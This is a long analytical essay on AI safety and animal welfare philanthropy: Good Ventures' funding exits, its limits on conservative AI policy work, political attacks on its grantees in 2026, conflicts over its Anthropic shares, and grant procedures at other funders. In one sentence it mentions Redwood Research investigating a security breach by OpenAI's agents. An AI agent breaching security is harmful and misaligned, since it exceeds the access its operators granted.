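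The field did not stop in the meantime. During 2025, Rethink developed its consciousness model and produced what it called the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. New York University held a workshop on the model with experts from major AI companies. But the work had little financial security. At the end of September 2025, the Rethink team responsible for it had $445,000 in restricted funds, about six and a half months of spending. (The team also works on other subjects, including how donors should choose between causes.)

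### AI companies make the subject respectable

When Moskovitz described his worry in June 2024, a donor could still have been one of the most prominent supporters of digital minds research. A year later, one of the most prominent supporters was Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. It had supported a 2024 report on AI welfare and hired Kyle Fish, a researcher in the field. In 2025, it arranged for an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to assess the welfare of one of its models. It also gave models a way to leave distressing conversations and made internal commitments about keeping promises. Longview counted 22 pages on the models' possible moral status in the 123-page document that Anthropic published with Claude 4.

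Anthropic also hired Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, who has written about the moral status of AI. Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness, three years after the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said one of its chatbots was sentient. A European code of practice for AI companies included risks to non-human welfare in its list of risks that companies should consider.

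Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that developers should not build AI that seems conscious, and that there was "zero evidence" that existing systems were conscious. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare, replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barriers to building conscious systems in the near future. Journalists reported that some chatbot users had developed delusions, such as believing that the chatbot was conscious or divine.

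These events probably made a grant less risky for Good Ventures. A journalist writing about people who worry that chatbots have feelings would find a large AI company a better subject than a foundation that paid a philosopher's salary. The public also had reasons unrelated to philanthropy to think about conscious AI, so refusing grants could do little to keep the subject separate from AI safety. The timing of Good Ventures' return fits this explanation, although Berger gave no reason for the return.

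However, a respectable subject can still cause confusion. Suleyman and the reports of delusions drew attention to people who believe too readily that a machine is conscious, a danger Moskovitz had not mentioned. If anything, this made careful research more useful, because a company that wants to discourage false beliefs about its chatbot needs some idea which beliefs are false. Longview reflected this change in its 2026 call, which gave more emphasis than the previous one to how society should respond to the possibility "or perception" that AI models have moral status.

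### Low conviction about insects

Moskovitz stopped funding insect welfare mainly because he doubted that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs, not because of its reputation. He wrote that the sums were small but kept adding up, and that the number of similar areas within farm animal welfare was growing.

People who accept the same facts about farms can disagree about which animals to help. Suppose the same sum could improve the lives of a million hens or a billion insects. The insects are the better choice if the improvement for one insect matters more than a thousandth as much as the improvement for one hen. Nobody can measure that ratio directly. A donor who doubts that insects feel anything will put it far below a thousandth, while a donor who thinks there is a reasonable chance that they suffer may put it above. This disagreement could easily outweigh every other part of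 the calculation.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty, and Rethink Priorities had studied which invertebrates might be sentient and how much weight to give the welfare of different species. Good Ventures' lack of conviction contributed to a decision to stop funding some of the research that could have changed its mind. It may have expected more research to leave the question just as open, since Moskovitz said he had already thought about it for a long time. But other donors could also learn from the results, so the research had some value even if it never persuaded him.

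An animal advocate in the 2024 discussion thought that fear of bad publicity would have prevented much of the movement's most valuable work. The commenter argued that groups outside effective altruism were already campaigning for chickens when the movement's donors arrived, but that a programme to stun shrimp before slaughter needed donors who were comfortable with odd ideas. In 2024, Rethink helped bring about a change in a retailer's shrimp policies that it expected to benefit 5 billion shrimp a year, if the retailer carries it out.

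The public explanation for Good Ventures' withdrawal from wild animal welfare is mostly second-hand. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that supports scientific research on wild animal welfare, wrote that several sources had assured it that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective. They said Good Ventures' board had simply chosen to concentrate on areas it had worked on for longer and believed in more. The reasons given were again low conviction and limited attention, although people breaking bad news to a grantee might not mention embarrassment.

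One commenter thought wild animal welfare had once been a serious reputational risk but had become much safer as the field developed. The original idea, that people should intervene in nature to reduce suffering, can sound alarming, but the commenter thought most outsiders who came across Wild Animal Initiative would see an ordinary scientific research group. The group's record supports this, since by late 2024 it had eight scientists with PhDs, and conferences that had once rejected its proposals were accepting them. So Good Ventures left the field just as the risk to its reputation seemed to be falling.

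### What the animal groups lost

Wild Animal Initiative had the most to lose. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6 million for the three years to June 2026, and this $2 million a year was about half of the charity's budget. Good Ventures honoured the whole grant, so the charity had two years' notice. Its donations from everyone else had already fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023.

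Wild Animal Initiative started cutting its spending well before the money ran out. If it had kept spending at the old rate until June 2026, it would have had to halve its budget almost immediately. For 2025, it planned to reduce its grants to outside scientists from $2 million to $670,000, a difference that would have paid for roughly 7 to 13 of its larger research grants. It kept most of its staff, which made sense for the charity because grants are easier to restart than a team. But in a young field, fewer grants mean fewer scientists trying the subject for the first time.

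Wild Animal Initiative also lost growth it had expected. It had thought Open Philanthropy might pay for new projects, such as a field trial of birth control for city rats as an alternative to poison. In late 2025, it was still looking for $169,000 to $240,000 to begin planning a research competition on rodent contraception.

New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program is much smaller. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2024) records an exit grant of $200,000 in July 2024, a month after the announcement. The grant kept the programme funded until August 2025.

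Rethink Priorities kept its Open Philanthropy funding for the main farmed animals, but could not use it for projects on invertebrates or wild animals. It wrote that Open Philanthropy had supported most of its work in these areas over the previous 18 months, and that without new money its work on shrimp and wild animals was at "severe risk". It was trying to raise $920,000 to keep its nine-person animal welfare team together for at least another year. Projects not yet funded included studies of less painful insecticides ($100,000) and a search for practical improvements for shrimp farms ($50,000).

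A year later, the damage looked limited. In 2025, Rethink coordinated the main insect welfare organisations, helped design new requests for shrimp producers and began a database of ways to help wild animals. Its spending on animals seems to have fallen only slightly, from roughly $2.6 million in 2024 to about $2.4 million in 2025. The 2025 figure combines Rethink's estimate of $1.6 million with a proportional share of central costs such as finance and personnel. Some projects fell behind, which Rethink blamed on staff shortages and a lack of suitable contractors. It had recently found money for a new post to lead its work on insects, shrimp and wild animals.

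### How far other donors filled the gap

The Navigation Fund was the main reason the losses were not worse. By late 2024, in roughly its first year of grantmaking, it had made a non-binding commitment to support through the end of 2026 all the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme had to drop.

Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* explains what this meant in practice. The charity expected about $1 million, which would match Open Philanthropy's rate of giving for the second half of 2026. New York University's programme received about $200,000 a year for another year and a half. The Navigation Fund also promised to maintain Rethink's insect work through 2026 and planned to fill the gap at the Shrimp Welfare Project, which had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80 to 90 percent of its money.

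The commitment did not cover Rethink's work on shrimp and wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative wrote that Rethink's wild animal programme had not been receiving Open Philanthropy's money for that purpose, so there was no grant to replace. That is hard to reconcile with Rethink's own account, unless most of the work Rethink had in mind was on invertebrates. Either way, the commitment was designed to protect existing grants and did little for groups that had been hoping for their first one.

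This partly fulfilled Moskovitz's hope that somebody who felt strongly about these areas would take over. Habryka had named McCaleb as one of the donors he thought the movement's stranger ideas had attracted, and McCaleb's foundation did step in. But wild animal welfare had not been one of the foundation's priorities, and the charity thought the foundation was wary of taking on too many areas. It was rescuing promising projects after another donor had left rather than choosing the field for its own sake.

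Wild Animal Initiative wrote that a new large donor could replace Open Philanthropy's funds but not the security they had provided. The charity had known Open Philanthropy for years and understood how it made decisions, while a donor new to the field might stop giving soon after starting. The charity therefore decided to aim for a budget that it could sustain without either donor by the end of 2027, and it cut its research grants even though the Navigation Fund had promised to cover the first six months of the gap.

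It also left the field dependent on one foundation again. The charity knew of no other funder that had any interest in its approach and could give on Open Philanthropy's scale. The Navigation Fund had also joined Longview's digital minds consortium, so a change in the fund's strategy could have affected almost every area in this section.

Smaller donors helped after Open Philanthropy's exit. The Animal Welfare Fund's *April to June 2025* report gave that exit as a reason to support Wild Animal Initiative, because each donation could now make more difference. The fund's *July to December 2025* report listed $137,000 for Crustacean Compassion, a British group, and a recommendation that a partner give $148,000 to shrimp campaigns. A group of donors described in Farmed Animal Funders' *Beneath the Surface* gave over $1.5 million to nine organisations working on aquatic animals, including fish,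 which Good Ventures had not stopped funding. Open Philanthropy had been giving $2 million a year to Wild Animal Initiative alone.

These donors treated the exit as a funding gap to fill, not as a warning about the work. But some of their money came from people who already gave to animal charities, so a grant to a shrimp campaign may have left less money for hens. Money from outside the movement would be a clearer gain, and Wild Animal Initiative received its first grants from outside foundations in 2025.

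The replacement funding also raised reputational worries. According to a comment under Wild Animal Initiative's update, the Navigation Fund did not publish a list of the groups it was rescuing because at least one of them feared bad publicity if named. In 2025, Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing Our Latest Movement Grants Disbursement* identified the recipient of a $50,000 grant only as "Insect welfare organisation", although the reason may not have been reputational. Secrecy may protect a charity, but it also makes it harder for other donors to see what still needs money.

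By late 2025, Wild Animal Initiative was planning to grow again. Its target budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, including two new staff, and it was only $267,000 short. In *RP is looking for project founders in neglected animal areas*, Rethink Priorities offered three to six months of funding to people who wanted to start organisations for insects, shrimp or wild animals, so that the movement would be ready for more money.

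Katz and colleagues (2026) report in *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* that five wild animal welfare groups estimated they could spend an additional $3.16 million to $8.23 million in 2027, counting only activities at least 75 percent as effective as their best current programme. Wild Animal Initiative accounted for the largest share of the total. A reader estimated the field's total income at around $5 million a year.

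Katz and colleagues also considered a separate fund for wild animals. General animal welfare funds tend to attract donors who care most about farmed animals, and their managers could drop wild animals in any given year. But a new fund would need scarce staff, and other grantmakers might assume that the field already had enough money. It would also take time to set up, and the Navigation Fund was due to decide in late 2026 whether to continue into 2027. Two years earlier, Wild Animal Initiative had thought its support was more likely than not to last through 2027, but less likely than not to last through 2028.

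## Conservative AI policy work and political attacks on the funder

AI laws in the United States usually need votes from both parties, so a funder's limits on funding conservative groups can matter out of proportion to the money involved. Moskovitz is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors, and by 2024 people in AI safety were arguing about whether his politics had cut the field off from Republicans. In 2026, some of the loudest attacks on his funding came from the right.

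### What Good Ventures would not fund

In 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz's role in the Democratic Party and desire to avoid anything that looked right-wing. Habryka worried most about groups that Open Philanthropy already funded, because a policy group that expects to lose its whole budget for working with Republicans will stay away from them, which will make AI policy more partisan.

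Another commenter, generally more comfortable than Habryka with political compromise, thought that even many of the bipartisan projects leaned left. The commenter suggested asking what share of a group's staff is Republican. The commenter said that a group whose staff are 90 percent Democrats can still do real bipartisan work, but that some such groups had hardly any Republican contacts and little interest in Republican ideas.

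Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, responded late that year with a list of corrections to what he saw as misconceptions. He wrote that almost all the American work was nonpartisan or bipartisan. Most people in the field leaned left, so he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected. His team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders". A reader asked whether it meant anything that he had not mentioned Good Ventures there.

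Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy but "pretty far" from what Habryka had described, and thought they might shift, which they did in October 2025. He also pointed out that Good Ventures funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, and he expected more of it after the party's victories in the 2024 elections.

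So Habryka was right that there was a limit, but he greatly overstated it. He was also right that many people would have read Muehlhauser's first comment to mean there was none. The reader who asked the question did not blame a donor for refusing to fund work that conflicted with its values, but argued that when a field depends so heavily on one donor, people need to know what that donor won't support. Someone who cares about conservative AI policy might do more good by earning money and donating it than by starting a group that the largest funder will turn down.

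### Scarce money or scarce proposals

Muehlhauser did not think the limit should change many people's plans, because a lack of money was not holding this work back. He wrote that millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre groups trying to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. After years of searching, his team had found only a few opportunities that seemed good enough.

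Habryka did not believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy never met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices that it and Good Ventures had made. He knew of one or two projects that had eventually found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful overall. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had simply considered those projects weak, and asked Habryka to send promising people to its open call for proposals.

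Both explanations predict a shortage of good proposals, either because hardly any conservatives worry about catastrophic risks from AI or because those who do expect a Democratic donor's advisers to reject them. Muehlhauser was in a better position to know how much money was available, but he could count only the proposals that reached him. Habryka did not identify anyone whom the limit had deterred. A rise in strong applications after October 2025 would give Habryka's view some support, although growing public interest in AI could also cause one.

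They also disagreed about how far other donors could replace Good Ventures. Muehlhauser acknowledged that these donors declined most of his team's recommendations, but said the recommendations together often got a group funded. That is possible. If five donors each independently accept 30 percent of the projects they see, a project sent to all five has an 83 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Real donors often share worries, so the true chance would be lower, perhaps much lower for a project that makes donors nervous.

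Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and cited a pooled fund with other donors as an example. Habryka guessed that the fund raised about $20 million a year from outside donors and credited Open Philanthropy with half of that. The resulting $10 million a year was less than 2 percent of the roughly $600 million that came from Good Ventures. But outside donors provided about 15 percent of the 2024 total, so Habryka's estimate was too high if their money is counted without a discount for credit. He had conceded that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI policy, the area he knew least about. The argument was about conservative AI policy, but neither of them gave a figure for it.

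A conservative group that finds other funding can still be attacked over alleged ties to effective altruism. The NBC News report *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes an attack by a writer named Schachtel on Humans First, a group that appeals to conservatives worried about AI. He alleged that members of the Center for AI Safety, which he called an effective altruist organisation, had founded Humans First as a sort of Trojan horse. By his account, they recruited an ally of Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, to make it look more conservative. Schachtel argued that effective altruism had a structural problem with conservative America because its donors were "all Bay Area progressives". If that view is common on the right, a few grants to conservative groups won't dispel it, and the groups that accept them may become targets.

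### Policy fellows in Congress

Another reason Muehlhauser wanted more donors was that he had seen cases in which an organisation could achieve more if little or none of its money came from Good Ventures. He also thought some groups might prefer a funder with no past or present connections to AI companies. Those connections had already caused trouble in Washington.

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of fellows who advise congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks on technology. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Three senators who were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Politico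 also listed large Open Philanthropy grants to think tanks, including $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

One critic in the article, the Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI systems already caused, such as bias and misinformation. She and others also thought the network's policies would help the leading AI companies, because only a few firms could cope with government licensing of advanced AI. Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic, in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests.

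Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated anyone involved. He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Several experts disputed this, but Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition doesn't settle who would have gained from licences, but it is evidence against the idea that the fellows were simply carrying out the company's wishes. The senators' offices that replied said that senators made their own decisions or that the fellow had only a limited role in AI policy.

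Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. Politico found an older document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

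Levine had stressed how separate Horizon was from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, thought this separation suggested an attempt to hide the connection. Distance from a funder can protect a grantee's independence, but it may look like concealment when a reporter later traces the money. Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" influencing Washington. That was too strong, since Open Philanthropy had described the fellowship on its website and Horizon had listed its fellows' placements on its own site.

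In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen AI and biosecurity researchers who were sceptical of the movement complained that its money was skewing the debate. One critic called the funding for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Choosing individual fellows more carefully would not answer this complaint, because it is about funder concentration and would apply even if every fellow were excellent and had no interest in effective altruism.

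### David Sacks and the change of name

The critics in Politico had mostly wanted more regulation of existing AI, but the next major attack came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who wanted less. In November 2025, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with the existential risks of AI. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. She concluded that the network was created from the top down and was not a grassroots movement.

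Sacks's main evidence that the money had changed public opinion was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The countries differ in many ways that could explain the gap, including their media, politics and recent economic growth, so the poll is very weak evidence that philanthropy changed public opinion. The $1 billion also covered efforts to study or reduce AI's risks, rather than an advertising campaign, and Open Philanthropy spent part of its share on technical research.

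Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognised, and that it also wanted AI's benefits for science and growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than what the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have had less influence on public fears than Sacks supposed. Adelstein also argued that a risk is no less serious because rich people take it seriously. But Weiss-Blatt's map supports the more modest claim that a few donors have paid for much of the organised work on these risks, as do the funding figures that the donors' own advisers publish.

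Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that same month. Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, wrote that the new name "better reflects our role as a philanthropic funder and advisor working with many donors". This fits what Berger had said for years about wanting to work with people besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Large organisations rarely choose a name in a few weeks, and Coefficient Giving did not present the change as a response to criticism, so Sacks's post probably did not prompt it. Intended or not, a name that new donors do not associate with one couple could still help the organisation's reputation.

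The funder's new name did not put off critics. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on the Tarbell Center, described the funder as a "grantmaking machine recently rebranded as Coefficient Giving". Tarbell pays journalists' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI at established newsrooms. Dossier traced a significant part of Tarbell's money to Moskovitz, whom it called a left-wing tech billionaire.

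### The campaign after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts viewed more than 170 million times. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

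Critics soon began looking into who had helped Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) alleged that Coxon had belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before he joined the industry, and that this network had helped stage his exit for the press. Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, had at first believed the story of a programmer who became alarmed by his own work, and he still thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel's account is accurate, Coxon's concern about AI was not a sudden conversion, but the help with publicity does not show that he was insincere.

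In October, Wang (2026) made a broader accusation in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. *INVESTIGATION* alleged that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. Part of the case concerned *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed in July. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and Wang linked both to effective altruism through jobs, donations and funders.

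Moskovitz's connection to the letter is indirect. Coefficient Giving provides most of the money for the Forecasting Research Institute, where Page Hedley is a senior adviser, and Hedley also helps to lead Guidelight. Wang also mentioned a talk that Hedley gave at an effective altruist conference in 2016, and $17.9 million that the FTX Future Fund had given to Longview Philanthropy. Hedley became a director of Longview more than a year after the FTX fund collapsed. These links show that people in a small field know one another and share funders, which would be true with or without a planned campaign. They also do not explain why 1,300 employees signed a letter asking the government to slow down their own industry.

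The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, because METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and because METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The paper also compared AI safety to the "censorship industry" that the foundation believes grew up around social media. Neither objection to METR depends on Moskovitz's money, so METR would have faced both with any funder.

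### Who amplified the attacks

In the most detailed study of this campaign, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston, too, had a position in the argument. He published the study in Model Republic, which has links to The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

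Johnston found that much of the material came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-backed advocacy group. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But some prolific critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and regarded talk of AI catastrophe as industry hype.

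Because Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing these arguments, his figures can't show what share of all criticism came from people with a financial interest. People reacting to the same huge news story would also be likely to publish a burst of similar posts, even without coordination. His evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that accounts with industry and government connections gave the attacks much of their reach.

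Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", while others defended selling chips to China. Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A paid post can still contain fair criticism, just as Coefficient Giving's defenders argue that a grantee's research shouldn't be dismissed because of who funded it.

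### The Anthropic shares

One of the accusations against METR does depend on Moskovitz's money. On 14 September 2026, Bass (2026) argued that METR could not be an independent judge of Anthropic, although Anthropic's chief executive had proposed it as an outside evaluator. Bass wrote that most of Good Ventures' portfolio was Anthropic shares, whose value had risen from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures has more to give to AI safety groups if Anthropic does well, and many of those groups lose money if it fails. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and could not afford to harm the company.

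The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Moskovitz and Tuna were funding this field before Anthropic existed, with $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million for the Georgetown centre by 2019, so their support predates the shares. The direct link to METR is less clear than Bass implied. Habryka wrote in 2024 that METR had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, although another commenter in the same discussion listed it among the main recipients.

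METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. It questioned the methodology of one of the company's risk reports, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered the dispute in October. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. An evaluator protecting a share price would probably have avoided saying so in the weeks around a stock market listing. Still, an evaluator that is strict about one report can be lenient on a bigger question, such as whether the company should release a model.

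The worry is reasonable, because a donor whose wealth depends on one company has a reason to prefer evaluators who are gentle with it, and grantees can guess this without being told. The donor could also benefit from harsh treatment of the company's competitors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, noted that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents. There is no sign that Redwood treated OpenAI unfairly, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and anyone who disliked Redwood's findings could point to the donor's shares in Anthropic. The same question will probably arise about new donors whose money comes from AI companies' share listings.

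Moskovitz had tried to deal with part of the problem early. In 2023, he told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved the shares to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). In the article, published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

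His statement makes it harder to claim that he funds AI safety groups to enrich Anthropic, since a slower Anthropic would presumably be worth less. The transfer is also a good answer to accusations that the couple is greedy. But it does not address Bass's argument, which is about grantees, and may even strengthen it, because a rise in the shares' value now adds directly to a charity's assets. Levine declined to tell the Times which non-profit holds the shares, so the public could not check whether it was the one that pays for AI safety work.

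Selling the Anthropic shares, or giving them to a charity outside AI, would do more to reduce the reputational risk. If the October 2026 plan to donate stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation covers these shares, the grantees' funder will no longer gain when Anthropic's value rises. The donation would be an expensive way to improve the funder's reputation, but it would also pay for bed nets.

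### Whether caution reduced the attacks

Good Ventures' caution did not keep it out of political fights. Critics attacked its support for policy fellows, think tanks, journalists and evaluators, all in programmes it had kept, and said almost nothing about insects or wild animals. Moskovitz's 2024 exit from those two areas probably does not explain this, because Politico's 2023 investigation also concentrated on policy work, when Good Ventures was still funding both. The critics of 2026 also used a ten-year-old conference talk, so they could have brought up old shrimp grants if they had found them useful.

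The limit on conservative groups may have done some harm by making it easier to describe AI safety as a left-wing project, but it probably made little difference. Moskovitz would still have been a major Democratic donor, and Schachtel's attack on Humans First suggests that critics would have called any conservative grantee a front.

The critics who spoke to Politico in 2023 thought the funder's network was too helpful to the big AI companies, while Sacks thought it was turning the public against AI. Caution could not have satisfied both, because a grant that reassured one side would often have annoyed the other. Critics also held Moskovitz responsible for things that grantees, or people several steps away from them, did on their own, as happened with the grant that people linked to Chesa Boudin.

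In 2024, the commenter who had complained about left-leaning bipartisan projects described Open Philanthropy's position as "lose-lose" because it avoided people who might say something strange or controversial but still had a poor reputation among many policy experts and journalists. The commenter blamed this partly on propaganda and partly on Open Philanthropy's own habits, such as being indirect and playing down how much one billionaire constrained its choices. Those habits, which were partly attempts to avoid criticism, may have lost it more trust than a few odd grantees would have.

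Caution may still have helped. Nobody can count the hostile articles it may have prevented, or the congressional offices that agreed to meet a think tank because they had found nothing embarrassing about its funder. Attacks also increased for reasons unrelated to grants. AI became a much bigger political issue, the industry set up groups to fight regulation, and the Anthropic shares became worth billions. Tallinn, a less cautious donor who continued to support Lightcone, is also on Weiss-Blatt's list. But comparing him with Moskovitz doesn't help much in judging whether caution worked, because Moskovitz gives far more money, and critics would have concentrated on him even if the two had funded exactly the same kinds of work.

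## How other funders handle the same risk

Funders differ in who can stop a grant over reputational risk. At Good Ventures, an objection from founders Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz is enough to stop one, and staff don't propose grants they expect the couple to oppose. The other main sources of AI safety funding divide this decision differently.

| Funder | Who chooses the grants | Who is publicly linked to them | What an objection does |
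|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Moskovitz and Tuna, on staff recommendations | Moskovitz and Tuna | Stops the grant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders, with the donor deciding how far to follow each | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | A recommender's objection removes only that person's support, but the organisers can stop a grant |
| Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund | Fund managers, with a review by the parent charity | The fund and the Centre for Effective Altruism | The parent charity can stop the grant |
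| Manifund | Individual donors and regrantors | The person who gives, on a public page | Critics can comment, but others can still give |
| Lightcone Commons | Each donor, often by following evaluators | The donors, sometimes only as a group | Removes only the objector's money |

Written rules about reputation are rare. The clearest is Lightcone Commons' ban on vetoes, though Habryka kept the right to refuse to route a particular payment through Lightcone's legal entities. The donor would then have to send the money directly.

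### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund reaches an allocation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Applications first go to "speculators", whom Tallinn or a fund adviser has chosen to make quick grants. A quick grant guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round. According to the fund, more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant. The recommenders who evaluate the round can add an application that no speculator supported, but they rarely do.

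Each recommender then estimates the value of the first dollars to an applicant and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, deciding whose judgement he would follow with his first million dollars and when he would switch to someone else's. Software combines all the estimates, shows him the resulting grants, and lets him adjust the amounts before committing. Habryka, who helped build the system, told Chen that having the donor decide last helps, because the donor can then catch recommenders who rank a good group low in the hope that someone else will fund it.

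Suppose three recommenders each have $1 million to allocate. Two refuse to fund a summer camp because of its founder's reputation, but the third would give it $300,000. The camp gets the $300,000, whereas a committee deciding by majority vote would have given it nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had 12 recommenders in three groups. Six worked on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with AI and concentrated power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people who might be left out of AI's benefits. Encode AI, which later helped to organise the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, received a recommendation of $516,000. The Freedom Track accounted for $504,000 of this, and the Main Track for only $12,000. The Main Track recommenders may have just preferred other groups, with no objection to Encode's reputation, but the result shows that a few enthusiastic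 recommenders can be enough to secure a large recommendation. The Freedom Track accounted for $14 million in total, or 41 percent of the round, although the fund had expected it to account for $2 million to $4 million.

Three of the 12 recommenders remained anonymous, while the published table names Tallinn as the source of every grant. An anonymous recommender could therefore support a disreputable group without damaging their own reputation, and Tallinn would take the blame. This works only if the donor doesn't much mind being blamed. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka illustrated the range of Tallinn's giving with advocacy for the legal rights of rivers, longevity research, and Pronatalist.org, which encourages people to have more children.

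The fund has also grown quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed expected grants of $19.9 million, all from Tallinn. In its main 2026 round, which Moskovitz helped to finance, the fund recommended more than three times as much, and its organisers now have a second large donor to satisfy.

### Habryka's complaint about the fund

Habryka told Chen in mid-2026 that he was proud of the S-Process but thought the fund's small board had become risk-averse. For example, he said a new rule permanently barred anyone who seemed to advocate violence, even in jokes where a fictional character did so. He said the board had also blocked quick grants to all advocacy organisations in the 2026 round, about 25 of which had been expecting the money. He guessed that this had delayed between $3 million and $10 million, including one grant of $500,000.

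A rule against advocating violence is easy to defend in a field whose members warn that AI could kill everyone, since one violent supporter could discredit all the others. The lifetime ban for fiction is much harder to defend, if Habryka described it correctly, because writers would have to guess how a board might read their jokes. The decision on advocacy may have had little to do with reputation, since American law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying and the groups could still receive money in the full round. But a round takes six to eight months, a long time for a small group that has already hired people.

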